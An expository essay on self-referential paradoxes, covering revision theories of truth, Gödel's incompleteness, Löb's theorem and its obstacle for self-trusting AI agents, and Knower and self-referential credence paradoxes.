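- Both of these two sentences are false.

The second sentence can't be true, because then it would be false. So it is false, and that makes the first true. This is the only consistent answer, and we reach it in one revision if we start by marking one sentence true and the other false. But if we start with both false, both become true, then both false again, and so on forever. S* must include this sequence, so it doesn't yield the obvious answer.

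Gupta and Belnap had already noticed a similar example. Their remedy is to consider only "fully varied" sequences, which eventually include every combination of values that the limit rule leaves open. At some point in such a sequence, the first sentence must be T and the second F, and both keep those values from then on.

Löwe prefers to treat the revision sequences themselves as the analysis rather than look for a single list of accepted sentences. L is a problem because no assignment of values survives revision, and the truth-teller is a problem because two do. For Cook's pair, exactly one survives. These results don't depend on a limit rule, and calling both L and the truth-teller "undefined" would hide the difference between them. For small examples, Löwe's approach seems the best reply to the charge of arbitrariness. It doesn't fully replace S* and S#, because finding out which general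 principles about truth hold still requires a way to get one verdict from many sequences.

Another objection is that the systems are too complicated. In 1993 Philip Kremer proved that for some circular definitions, no computer-checkable set of axioms and rules generates exactly the sentences that S* accepts, and that the same is true of S#. The set of accepted sentences has a complexity of at least Π¹₂, and Gian Aldo Antonelli showed that it is never higher. Roughly, deciding whether a sentence is in such a set may require answering a question of the form "For every set of whole numbers, is there another set related to it in such-and-such a way?" That is far harder than deciding which statements of arithmetic are true, which no computer program can do either. Löwe calls this "too complicated for comfort". Requiring fully varied sequences can raise the complexity further.

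Much of the difficulty comes from the infinite stages. Gupta's *Finite Circular Definitions* studies definitions whose revision process is finite, and some systems that use only finite sequences have complete sets of rules. The three witnesses, for instance, needed only three revisions. Gupta and Belnap can also answer that they are describing what "true" means, not giving people a procedure for deciding what is true. But the objection matters more to anyone who wants to use the theory to model how a person thinks, since nobody reaches stage ω.

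### How far the comparison with a mind goes

The contrary man has the same table as L. If he expected to give in, he would refuse, so he corrects his forecast to "I will refuse". But if he expected to refuse, he would give in, so he corrects it again. The man who takes "I always give in" as a verdict on his character has the truth-teller's table, because he fulfils whichever forecast he starts with. Someone who puts on his left shoe first, whatever he expects, is like the sentence about snow. If he starts with the wrong forecast, he corrects it once.

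Revising truth values and forecasting one's own conduct share a structure. In both, a rule takes a yes-or-no answer and returns a yes-or-no answer, and we want to know which answers come back unchanged, as fixed points. Löwe shows that an assignment of truth values survives revision exactly when it is consistent with all the sentences in the set. Likewise, a person's firm forecast of his own conduct can be right only if it is a fixed point. André Chapuis has applied revision sequences to rational choice, where beliefs about what one will do can depend on themselves in a similar way.

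Revising our hypothesis about L does not change L. The stages are steps in our reasoning, which we could write down in any order and at any speed, and L has no correct verdict at any of them. When the contrary man changes his forecast, however, he changes what he is going to do. Before he thought about the matter, he may have been about to give in, in which case someone else could have correctly forecast that he would. That forecast became wrong when he made it himself.

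For the same reason, an outsider such as the man's sister, who can silently predict what he will do, is in a better position than an outsider who judges L. Suppose Ana says, "L is not true." The revision theory treats her remark just as it treats L, so it flips too, even though it isn't about itself and seems only to report that L has failed. Orilia and Varzi, following Haim Gaifman, regard this as a weakness. Gupta and Belnap reply that anyone who calls L untrue can be told that it must then be true, since that is just what L states. The sister faces no such objection, because her brother will either give in or refuse, and her silent prediction doesn't affect which he does.

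Yablo made the related criticism that the theory tacitly assumes one of the starting hypotheses is correct. For example, it accepts "L is true or L is not true" but accepts neither half. This assumption is debatable for L but harmless for the man's conduct, because exactly one of "he will give in" and "he will refuse" will be correct.

"Revision" can also mean changing one's beliefs in response to news. Suppose Ana believes that it is raining, and that the concert is off if it rains. She then learns that the concert is on, so she has to give up one of those beliefs. Löwe shows how to represent a case of this form as a revision sequence by keeping the news fixed while everything else is open to revision. Two assignments survive, one for each belief she might give up. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* explains that standard theories of belief revision also assume that the world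 does not change during the process. Both assumptions are reasonable for a concert but fail for the contrary man, because learning that he is about to give in changes what he is about to do, so he can't keep that news fixed while he adjusts his other beliefs.

The comparison therefore supports conclusions about which forecasts could be correct while a person holds them, but few about what he will go through. If the rule changes every yes-or-no answer, no firm forecast will be correct once he holds it, however intelligent or well informed he is. But he won't necessarily swing back and forth. He may give up after two rounds, or somebody may ask him for the third time while he is still thinking, and then he acts on whatever he expects at that moment.

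When a revision sequence in logic cycles forever, the reason may be that it revises every sentence at once, as Cook's pair shows. Suppose both sentences start out marked false and we revise only the first. It becomes true, since at least one of the two is false. If we then revise the second, it stays false because the first is true. This is the right answer, and reaching it took no limit stages. People usually reconsider their beliefs a few at a time, so they might settle where the official sequence doesn't. Changing the order doesn't stabilize L, because there is only one sentence to revise.

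A person's rule can also change, whereas the rule for "true" stays the same however many times logicians apply it. The contrary man may notice that he always does the opposite of what he expects, tire of this and stop, and from then on his forecasts follow a different table.

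## Why learning that one is consistent leaves a new unknown

When the contrary man adopts a firm forecast of what he will do, the forecast becomes wrong. A mathematical theory usually has a different problem when it gains a true axiom about itself, such as one stating that it is consistent. The axiom stays true, but it describes the theory as it was before the addition. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931, the enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency.

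### What the theorem requires

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, stated precisely enough that a computer can check whether a series of lines is a proof. The theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The usual example of a formal theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for mathematical induction, a method of proof unrelated to expecting past regularities to continue.

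Gödel assigned numbers to statements and proofs, so claims about proofs became claims about numbers. For a theory T, let □A be the arithmetical statement that T proves A. Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, is then "not □(0 = 1)". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that if T is consistent, has axioms a computer can recognise and includes enough arithmetic, then T does not prove Con(T).

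Each condition matters. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent, so we have reason to reject a theory that proves its own consistency. A theory of addition without multiplication is too weak for the theorem to apply, and Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that one such theory proves or disproves every statement in its language.

Whether PA can prove its own consistency also depends on how □ is defined. J. Barkley Rosser devised a version that counts a proof of A only if no proof of "not A" has a smaller number. If PA is consistent, exactly the same statements are provable in Rosser's sense as in the ordinary one. Yet PA can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense. This gives little reassurance that PA is consistent, since Rosser's definition would disregard a proof of 0 = 1 that came after a proof of 0 ≠ 1.

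The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* says that the theorem concerns only proofs in T, and that people may have a convincing proof of T's consistency by other means. Soon after Gödel's result, Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA is consistent using an assumption that PA cannot prove, namely that one cannot descend forever through the ordinal numbers below the infinite ordinal ε₀.

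### Adding one axiom at a time

Someone who accepts T has good reason to accept Con(T) as well, and can add it as an axiom. The new theory, T₁, proves Con(T) in one line. But T₁ also meets the conditions of Gödel's theorem, so it cannot prove Con(T₁). Adding that statement gives T₂, which cannot prove Con(T₂), and so on:

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + Con(Tₙ).

*Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) presents the sequence for theories that are *Σ₁-sound*, which roughly means they never prove that a number with some checkable property exists when none does. Each theory in the sequence is then strictly stronger than the one before.

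Without that condition, learning that one is consistent can make one inconsistent. Let U be PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". U is consistent, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. Now add the true statement Con(U). PA is part of U, so Con(U) implies that PA is consistent, and the enlarged theory proves both that PA is consistent and that it is not. Someone who reasoned in U could be consistent, learn this from a friend, and become inconsistent by believing it. This is an example of the first of the three claims about self-knowledge, in which the learnt fact becomes false. As with Ana's ignorance of the rain, a dated version of the fact remains true, because Con(U) is about the original axioms.

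If T is sound, each consistency statement stays true when we add it as an axiom, and the sequence never ends. We can't replace the sequence with a single axiom that also covers itself. Gödel's methods do let us write such an axiom, "The theory consisting of T and this axiom is consistent." But adding it to T gives a theory that proves its own consistency in one line, so by the second incompleteness theorem that theory is inconsistent.

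### Continuing past the finite stages

At stage ω, the first infinite stage, we can combine the axioms of all the finite stages. The combined theory proves that each Tₙ is consistent, but not its own consistency. In work published in 1939, Alan Turing added the statement of its consistency as an axiom at stage ω+1 and continued to later stages.

Turing found what looks like a way to overcome incompleteness. A *universal* statement here is one that claims every whole number has some property that a computer can check one number at a time. Fermat's last theorem can be put in this form. Turing proved that for any true universal statement, the sequence can be set up so that the theory at stage ω+1 proves it, as Walsh (2021) explains in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*.

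The catch is that one can set up the sequence in different ways. To state that the theory at stage ω is consistent, one first needs a finite description of its infinitely many axioms. An *ordinal notation* supplies one by describing how the stages are arranged, and the same stage has many notations.

A simplified version of Turing's trick shows how much this choice can hide. Take the list "all the axioms of PA, and also 0 = 1 if Fermat's last theorem has a counterexample". There is no counterexample, so the list contains exactly the axioms of PA. But if we add the axiom that the theory on this list is consistent, we can prove Fermat's last theorem in a few lines, because a counterexample would put 0 = 1 on the list. We would have no reason to trust the new axiom unless we already knew the theorem was true. Turing hid something similar in the description of stage ω, because it can't be hidden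 in the finite stages.

Turing saw the problem and wrote, "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value." No single notation works for all true universal statements either. If one did, it would give a consistent theory that proved them all from axioms a computer could list, and Gödel's results rule that out.

Solomon Feferman extended the idea in 1962 by using *reflection* instead of consistency. Reflection for T adds, for every statement A, the axiom "if T proves A, then A". Con(T) in effect does this only for universal statements. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) says that Turing had conjectured that repeating this kind of reflection would eventually prove every truth of arithmetic. Feferman showed that it would not, but that repeating a stronger kind would. The stronger kind has axioms of the form "if, for every number x, T proves that x has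 property F, then every number x has F".

Feferman's proof also relies on specially designed descriptions of the axioms. Pakhomov and colleagues worked out how many stages are needed if one may use any computable ordering. For a true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z...", followed by a checkable condition, ω+1 stages are enough. More generally, ωⁿ+1 stages are enough for a true statement with 2n+1 alternating quantifiers (phrases like "for every" and "there is"), starting with "for every". The researchers regard the existence of such bounds as a negative result. Turing had hoped to measure a theorem's depth by the number of stages needed to prove it, but a suitably chosen notation makes very difficult truths provable at an early stage.

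*Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) describes Turing's partial remedy of allowing only carefully selected notations. This has worked well for many familiar theories. Lev Beklemishev measures a theory by how many consistency axioms one must add to a weak starting theory, using a fixed natural notation, to match its universal theorems. PA measures ε₀ and PA with Con(PA) measures ε₀ × 2, so the one extra axiom adds as many steps as PA itself takes. But nobody has precisely defined a "natural" notation, as Walsh stresses, and natural notations are not guaranteed to lead to every true universal statement.

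### Löb's theorem

Instead of proving its own consistency, a theory might prove that its proofs are reliable, through statements of the form "if this theory proves A, then A". Martin Löb showed in 1955 when a theory can prove such a statement, while answering a question from Leon Henkin about a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability. Henkin's sentence resembles the truth-teller, "This sentence is true", which keeps whichever truth value it starts with under revision. But Henkin's sentence does not allow either value, because it is provable and, in PA's case, therefore true.

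Löb's theorem is more general. **If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.** The proof uses three facts about provability, now called the derivability conditions:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- T proves □A → □□A.

It also needs a sentence B that amounts to "If T proves this sentence, then A". Gödel's methods give a B for which T proves B ↔ (□B → A). The derivation follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, with some steps rearranged. It starts by supposing that T proves □A → A.

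1. T proves B → (□B → A), which is half of the equivalence.
2. So T proves □B → □(□B → A), by the first two conditions.
3. So T proves □B → (□□B → □A), by the second condition again.
4. T proves □B → □□B, by the third condition.
5. So T proves □B → □A, from steps 3 and 4.
6. So T proves □B → A, from step 5 and the supposition.
7. So T proves B, by the other half of the equivalence.
8. So T proves □B, by the first condition.
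9. So T proves A, from steps 6 and 8.

The sentence B is modelled on Curry's paradox, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then its if-clause is true, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that conditional is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists. With "provable" in place of "true", the argument shows only that if B is provable, then A is *provable* (step 5). To get from there to A itself, T must already prove that if A is provable, then A holds.

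Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is 0 = 1. If T proved that 0 = 1 is not provable, it would also prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", and so it would prove 0 = 1.

A consistent theory therefore cannot prove "whatever I prove is true" for every statement. It can prove this only for statements it already proves, where the assurance adds nothing. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) mentions that the logician Raymond Smullyan called such reasoners "modest". We can add reflection for T from outside, as new axioms, but these cover only proofs in T, not proofs that use the new axioms.

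### An agent that must prove its successor safe

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to machines that build or rewrite other machines. Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam, and opens a gate only after proving in T that this won't flood the town. Its owners propose replacing it with a faster program that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. Before handing over control, the old program must prove that the new one won't flood the town.

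The natural argument for trusting the new program is that it will open a gate only if T proves that this is safe, so whatever it does will be safe. This assumes that if T proves an action is safe, then it is safe, even for actions that nobody has yet considered. But the old program reasons in T, and by Löb's theorem T proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. Checking every future action beforehand would defeat the purpose of having a faster successor. So the old program rejects a replacement that is exactly as careful as itself.

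The old program could accept a successor that used a weaker theory. If its own theory is T plus reflection for T, it can approve a successor that reasons in T. A program that started a hundred levels up could begin a chain of a hundred replacements, each approved by the one before it. Their theories would get weaker at each step, reversing Gödel's sequence, and the last program could approve no successor. This difficulty is called the *Löbian obstacle*. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats it as a barrier to trusting any reasoner more powerful than oneself.

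Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided running out of levels by giving two endless chains in which each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's theory falls below a set strength. But such chains can fail in another way. If the goal is for someone eventually to press a button, each agent may prove that its successor will ensure the button gets pressed and leave the job to that successor, so nobody ever presses it.

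A method called *parametric polymorphism* bases the reasoning on an unspecified number, κ. A comment on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that these agents never learn anything about κ, so no agent far down the chain discovers that κ was too small and has to stop. But their assurances also depend on κ, and they can't prove that it is large.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting the second agent think but not act. At the dam, the new program could search for proofs while the old one kept control of the gates. Similarly, a program that rewrites itself could put some of its code off limits. Both arrangements work by giving up part of the first agent's goal, which was to hand over the whole job.

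Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* describes agents who don't always know whether they know something, and for whom Löb's theorem cannot be derived. Such a logic may suit people better than one that assumes perfect introspection. Changing the logic doesn't help the dam program, because the derivability conditions are facts about proof in T, and the program can't drop them while it relies on such proofs.

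Another option is to stop requiring proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this. It defines one agent as trusting another if the first would not choose to modify the second, given the chance. Its agents use *updateless decision theory*, which recommends whatever an agent would have wanted to commit to before knowing which situation it would face.

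In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation in advance. If results depend only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, because a plan without the modification could produce the same behaviour. But this agent doesn't have to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee, because it has already settled those choices.

An agent that chooses one action at a time has to rely on its expectations about its other choices, and it can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose an agent will choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it does better to choose red now, though green twice would pay more. Demski and colleagues first rule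 out such cases by assumption, and concede that the agent then trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They then replace this with narrower assumptions, one of which they still call "faith". Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements, achieve a limited form of self-trust in a different way.

### A pattern that survives being noticed

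None of this seems anti-inductive in the original sense. Each theory in Gödel's sequence fails to prove its own consistency, and that pattern still holds now that everyone in the field knows about it. A logician can write down Con(T₁₇) before anyone has adopted T₁ and correctly say which theories in the sequence will prove it.

The theories themselves prove much of this. T proves that if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T), but it can't prove the if-clause. Some general principles about provability can be written with □ and ordinary connectives such as "and", "not" and "if". Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that the ones PA can prove are exactly the theorems of GL, a simple logic whose main axiom is a version of Löb's theorem. A computer can decide whether any given formula is a theorem of GL.

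The objection is right about the word, but it doesn't weaken the second claim about self-knowledge, that learning one fact can leave another to learn. The new fact need not be a surprise. In one sense, though, the new unknown isn't new. T₁ proves everything that T proves and more, so it leaves fewer statements unproved. Con(T₁) was already true before anyone adopted T₁, and T couldn't prove it either. Adopting T₁ changes which statement a reasoner would have to prove to vouch for its current theory, from Con(T) to Con(T₁). By contrast, when the woman with the persistent relatives notices her habit, she adds an event to her own history that would not otherwise have happened.

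Whether people are subject to the same limit is much less certain, and philosophers dispute most attempts to apply Gödel's theorems to the mind. Nobody's beliefs are a fixed list of axioms, and most people probably believe a few things that contradict each other. Someone can also be almost certain that ordinary arithmetic is consistent because generations of mathematicians have used it without finding a contradiction, and the theorem doesn't make that confidence unreasonable. The dam program is stuck because its rule accepts only proof, not evidence of this kind.

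## Beliefs about one's own beliefs

People believe things on weaker evidence than the proof the dam program requires, but their beliefs about their own beliefs can also lead to contradictions. Let S be the sentence "Ana does not believe S", or, in Ana's words, "I do not believe this sentence." If she believes S, she has a false belief. If she doesn't, S is a truth she doesn't believe. Neither case is paradoxical, since everyone has some false beliefs and nobody believes every truth. A contradiction arises only if we also assume that Ana reasons well and knows what she does and doesn't believe.

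### One assumption at a time

Suppose Ana understands S and believes whatever follows from her other beliefs. If she believes S, she must also believe that she doesn't believe it. She is then wrong about herself, but her beliefs don't yet contradict one another.

We can now add *positive introspection*, the assumption that whenever Ana believes something, she believes that she believes it. If she believed S, she would believe both that she believes it and that she doesn't. If we also assume her beliefs are consistent, it follows that she doesn't believe S. There is still no paradox. S is true, and Ana has a blindspot for it, much as the poet did for "I am a poet but I do not know it."

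The contradiction comes with *negative introspection*, the assumption that whenever Ana doesn't believe something, she believes that she doesn't. We have just seen that she doesn't believe S, so she believes that she doesn't believe S. That is what S states, so she believes S after all. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, proved a formal version of this result without assuming that any of Ana's beliefs are true.

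Negative introspection is easy to give up, because people haven't noticed most of the things they don't believe. But a contradiction still follows if we replace it with a kind of self-confidence. Suppose Ana believes, of every statement, that if she believes it, it is true. She can then reason, "If I believed S, it would be true, and then I wouldn't believe it. So I don't believe S." Her conclusion is S itself, so she now believes S. By positive introspection, she also believes that she believes S, which contradicts her conclusion. Richmond Thomason published a theorem of this kind in 1980.

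Ana's self-confidence looks like the weak point. She would plainly be wrong to believe S, so she has no reason to think that S would be true if she believed it. But this reply doesn't work for knowledge, because nobody can know something false.

### The Knower paradox

Let N be the sentence "Ana does not know N." If Ana knew N, then N would be true and she would not know it, which is a contradiction. So Ana does not know N. This is exactly the sentence N, so we have proved N. Bolander notes that someone else can know N without difficulty. But if Ana follows the same proof, she will know N too, which contradicts the proof's conclusion.

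Ana couldn't know her friend's remark about the rain in Lisbon either, but she had no way to work out that it was true. The Knower paradox is worse because she can prove N.

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the paradox in 1960, using a slightly different sentence, which amounts to "Ana knows that this sentence is false." Gorbow (2025), in *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge*, gives an exact statement of their theorem. It rules out a theory that contains arithmetic and has these principles for every sentence:

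- If Ana knows something, it is true.
- Ana knows that if she knows it, it is true.
- If Ana knows something, she knows whatever arithmetic proves to follow from it.

In 1963 Montague reduced the list to two principles. The first is again that whatever Ana knows is true, and the second is that she knows whatever the theory proves. The argument about N needs only these, because N follows from the first, and the second then implies that Ana knows N.

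Bolander presents versions of these results as different selections from one list of principles. In the table, "accepts" means "knows" in Montague's column and "believes" in the other two. No theory can have all the principles marked in any one column.

| Principle, for every sentence | Montague | Thomason | Bolander |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she accepts is true | yes | | |
| She accepts that if she accepts it, it is true | yes | yes | |
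| She accepts basic arithmetic | yes | yes | yes |
| If she accepts "A" and "if A, then B", she accepts "B" | yes | yes | yes |
| She never accepts a statement and its negation | | yes | yes |
| If she accepts something, she accepts that she does | | yes | yes |
| If she doesn't accept something, she accepts that she doesn't | | | yes |

Arithmetic is on the list because Gödel numbering lets us construct sentences like S and N in it. Provability in Peano arithmetic satisfies several of the principles but avoids the contradiction because it fails the second one, by Löb's theorem.

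S and N are contrived, but Bolander gives an example in which the self-reference is unintended. A robot knows where the black, dotted and white blocks are. Somebody adds a striped block and asks the robot to put it on the dotted one. The robot should ask where the striped block is, so it has to recognise that it knows nothing about that block. But if it knows the sentence "I know nothing about the striped block", then it does know something about the striped block, and the sentence is false. A programmer who noticed the problem could remove it by defining "about" more carefully.

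### A sentence about one's own credence

An intermediate credence rescued one version of the contrary man, who could correctly expect to give in with a chance of 0.5. Credences don't rescue Ana so easily. Let X be the sentence "Ana's credence in X is below 1/2." If her credence is below 1/2, X is true, so a perfectly accurate credence would be 1. If her credence is 1/2 or more, X is false, so a perfectly accurate credence would be 0. Treating the truth of X like the chance of an act, her response function is

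b(p) = 1 if p < 1/2, and b(p) = 0 if p ≥ 1/2.

No value of p gives b(p) = p. Ana gets closest to the truth with a credence of exactly 1/2, which is still 1/2 away from it.

A credence of 1/2 is reasonable for the toss of a fair coin, even though it doesn't match the truth. But Ana can't treat X like a coin toss if she knows her own credences. In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) proves that no credence in X satisfies both introspection and the laws of probability, which require her credences in a statement and its negation to add up to 1. If her credence in X is at least 1/2 and she is certain that it is, then she is certain that X is false, so her credence in X should be 0. If it is below 1/2 and she is certain of that, then she is certain that X is true, so her credence should be 1.

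The proof depends on Ana knowing which side of 1/2 her credence is on. Campbell-Moore describes a result by Paul Christiano and colleagues that the laws of probability are compatible with slightly imprecise introspection. Ana could have a credence of 1/2 in X and be certain that this credence lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but be unsure whether it is below 1/2.

### Whether incoherence can be rational

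In *Paradox and Belief* (2011), the philosopher Michael Caie argued that some treatments of such paradoxes lead to surprising conclusions about what rational people's beliefs are like. In a 2013 article, he argued that sentences like X can make it rational to break the laws of probability. One reason was the clash with introspection, and the other came from James Joyce's well-known 1998 argument for obeying those laws.

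Joyce scores credences by how far they are from the truth. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of the squared distances, so lower is better. If someone's credences break the laws of probability, some other set of credences would score better however the world turned out. Caie objected that this comparison is wrong when the credences themselves affect how the world turns out. On this view, Ana should score each possible set of credences in the world that would result from her having it.

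If her credences in X and in its negation have to add up to 1, the best choice is 1/2 in each. X is then false, both credences are 1/2 away from the truth, and the score is 1/4. If she instead keeps a credence of 1/2 in X and becomes certain of its negation, X is still false, but only the first credence is off, and the score falls to 1/8. No other credences do as well. By Caie's test, her best credences are therefore 1/2 in X and 1 in its negation, which add up to 3/2.

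Campbell-Moore replies that the same test gives bad results for other sentences. Let Y be "Ana's credence in Y is no more than 1/2." By the test, Ana should have credence 1/2 in Y and 0 in its negation. Introspection requires her to be certain that her credence in Y is no more than 1/2, and therefore to be certain of Y, but her credence in Y is only 1/2. So if Ana gives up the laws of probability to keep introspection, as Caie suggested in the first argument, she loses introspection too by following the second.

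The best credences by this test can also differ between two obviously equivalent sentences, such as 1/2 in X and 0 in "X and X". The best credence can even be negative. If a sentence is true exactly when Ana's credence in it is between −1/4 and 1/2, her most accurate credence is −1/4. We can forbid negative credences, but we then need a reason other than accuracy.

Another difficulty is that the recommendation depends on how we measure accuracy. Campbell-Moore uses a sentence Z that is true if Ana's credence in Z is at most 0.5, or if it is at most 0.6 and her credence in Z's negation is at least 0.2. The two serious candidates are a credence of 0.5 in Z and 0 in its negation, and a credence of 0.6 in Z and 0.2 in its negation. Z is true in both cases, so we measure each pair's distance from 1 and 0. The squared distances add up to 0.25 for the first pair and 0.20 for the second, so the second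 is more accurate by the Brier score. The plain distances add up to 0.5 and 0.6, so the first is more accurate by that measure. In Joyce's original argument, by contrast, a wide range of measures all lead to the laws of probability.

Another standard argument for those laws is that anyone who breaks them, and bets accordingly, will accept a set of bets that is bound to lose money. But every credence in X has this problem. If Ana's credence is 1/2 or more, a bookmaker who knows it can sell her a bet on X at that price, and X is false. If it is lower, he can buy the bet from her, and X is true. Either way, she loses at least 50 cents on a one-dollar bet. Campbell-Moore shows that one natural way to keep such losses small amounts to minimising the plain distances, so it conflicts with the Brier score over Z. Campbell-Moore advises against betting in line with one's credences in such cases. Someone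 who knows that her credence in X is 1/2 can work out that X is false, so she has no reason to pay 50 cents for a bet on it.

The dispute reflects two views of what rationality requires. Caie treats adopting a credence as an act, and asks which credence would make Ana most accurate if she adopted it. Campbell-Moore follows Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein, who hold that credences should fit the world, and that changing the world to fit them doesn't count in their favor. On this view, Ana should judge possible credences by what she currently believes about the world. Suppose her credence in X is 1/3. She knows it is below 1/2, so she knows X is true, and a credence of 1 looks best. Once she adopts that credence, 0 looks best, and then 1 again, as in the revision sequence for the Liar.

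Caie's test makes more sense as advice about which credence Ana should take a pill to acquire than as an account of what she has reason to believe. If her credence in X is 1/2 and she knows it, she has conclusive evidence that X is false, yet by the test she should stay at 1/2. But on the rival view, there is no credence she can keep.

One response is to stop requiring a credence to be a single number. According to the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, Campbell-Moore uses fixed points in a 2021 chapter to find indeterminate states of belief that don't undermine themselves. Suppose it is indeterminate whether Ana's credence in X is 0 or 1. When she reconsiders, 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0, so the pair stays the same. Bowen (2021) argues in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* that a rational person should suspend judgment about sentences like X.

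### What each remedy costs

These paradoxes use sentences that refer to themselves, so one remedy is to use a language that doesn't allow such sentences. In such a language, "Ana believes that" is an *operator*, which attaches to a sentence to make a longer one, as "it is not the case that" does. S requires a *predicate*, a phrase that applies to names of sentences, as "is five words long" does. Bolander reports that many researchers who design reasoning systems have chosen operators to avoid these paradoxes.

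The drawback is that Ana can say very little about her beliefs in general. She can say that she doesn't know the striped block is on the floor, but not that some of her beliefs are false, or that her sister knows at least as much about skiing as she does. A logician can partly make up for this by writing out a principle such as "If Ana knows it, it is true" separately for each sentence. Campbell-Moore points out that this can replace a claim about all sentences, but not a claim that a sentence of a certain kind exists.

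Another approach sorts beliefs into levels, as Tarski did for truth, so that each belief can be about only those below it. Campbell-Moore objects that ordinary language has no such levels, because we use one notion of belief for sentences of every kind. Whether a remark refers to itself can also depend on circumstances that can't be discovered from its wording. Suppose Smith, who is running for prime minister, says he has little confidence in anything the next prime minister says today. If Smith goes on to win, his own remark was one of those he was talking about.

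We can also let the language contain S and N without applying the principles in the table to them. In 1988 Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved that Montague's and Thomason's principles are consistent if we apply them only to certain "regular" sentences. But Bolander points out that operators could also express everything these sentences express. An agent could write "Some of my beliefs are false", but the principles would not cover that sentence.

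Bolander proposes drawing a graph with an arrow from each sentence to the sentences it refers to. The arrows from "Ana knows that she doesn't know that the black block is on the dotted one" lead step by step to a sentence about the blocks and stop there, while the arrows from N lead back to N. Bolander uses the graph to find much larger sets of sentences that leave out the paradoxical ones, and proves that the principles are consistent when applied to these sets. Ana can still write N, but she can't apply her usual principles to it. Bolander argues that she loses nothing by this, because no useful conclusion depends on reasoning about N.

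That is plausible for N, but Gorbow gives an example of self-reference that does useful work. When the father of the muddy children speaks, they all come to know that someone is muddy, and also that they are all in this situation. One can therefore define common knowledge with a sentence that refers to itself, roughly "Everyone knows that someone is muddy, and everyone knows this sentence." (Bolander uses the more familiar definition, which doesn't need self-reference.)

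Gorbow keeps all sentences in one language and applies the principles to every one of them, but replaces the principle that leads to the contradiction, "If Ana knows 'A', then A", with "If Ana knows 'A', then 'A' is true." The change matters because the system doesn't have "If 'A' is true, then A" for every sentence. Suppose again that Ana knows N. It follows that N is true, but we can't infer N itself, so we don't reach a contradiction. Gorbow proves the system consistent using revision sequences, in which any finite selection of its axioms holds after enough revisions.

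Ana can then make general statements about her knowledge and apply the principles to all of them. But she can no longer move freely between calling a sentence true and asserting it. The system contains the Friedman–Sheard theory of truth, so it too is ω-inconsistent. Campbell-Moore treats credences similarly, rewording the introspection principle to begin "If it is true that Ana's credence is at least 1/2".

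### Cases without odd sentences

Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "You will recover if and only if you don't expect to," perhaps because patients who expect to recover skip their exercises. Suppose also that the patient believes the doctor, reasons perfectly and always knows what he does and doesn't expect. If he expects to recover, he can work out that he won't, and if he doesn't expect to, he can work out that he will. He is in the same position with "I will recover" as Ana is with S, even though "I will recover" is about his body and doesn't mention beliefs or other sentences.

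Campbell-Moore adapts a similar case from Hilary Greaves, in which an insecure boss will promote Alice if and only if her credence that she will get the promotion is below 1/2. Campbell-Moore notes that treating belief as an operator doesn't help with such cases, because the contradiction returns once we add the boss's policy as an assumption. Restricting the principles to harmless sentences doesn't help either, because "I will recover" and "I expect to recover" are both harmless, so the restricted principles still apply to them.

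Ana can't doubt that X is true exactly when her credence in it is below 1/2, because arithmetic alone proves it. The patient, however, can doubt the doctor, and Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that he should. In their view, a rational person never accepts that he is an *anti-expert* on a question, someone whose opinions about it are reliably wrong. But if the doctor's claim rests on a careful study of a thousand earlier patients, it would be strange if the patient had to reject it only because he knows his own mind so well. Campbell-Moore suggests that once we have an account of what a rational person should do about X, we can apply it to Alice too, and allow her to learn that she is an anti-expert.

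The problem can therefore arise outside language too. It arises when a fact depends on whether someone believes it, and that person knows about both the dependence and their own beliefs. If a language can name its own sentences, there will always be such facts for anyone who uses it and accepts basic arithmetic. Without such a language, whether there are any depends on the person's circumstances, such as having an illness or a boss that responds to what they believe.

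The theorems also describe reasoners with better self-knowledge than people have. A real patient draws only some of the conclusions that follow from his beliefs, and may not know whether his credence is 0.49 or 0.51. His chance of recovery is also unlikely to drop from 1 to 0 at a precise level of confidence. If it fell gradually as he became more hopeful, as the woman's chance of giving in fell when she expected to, some credence would match his actual chance of recovery.

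## Why a system cannot always predict itself

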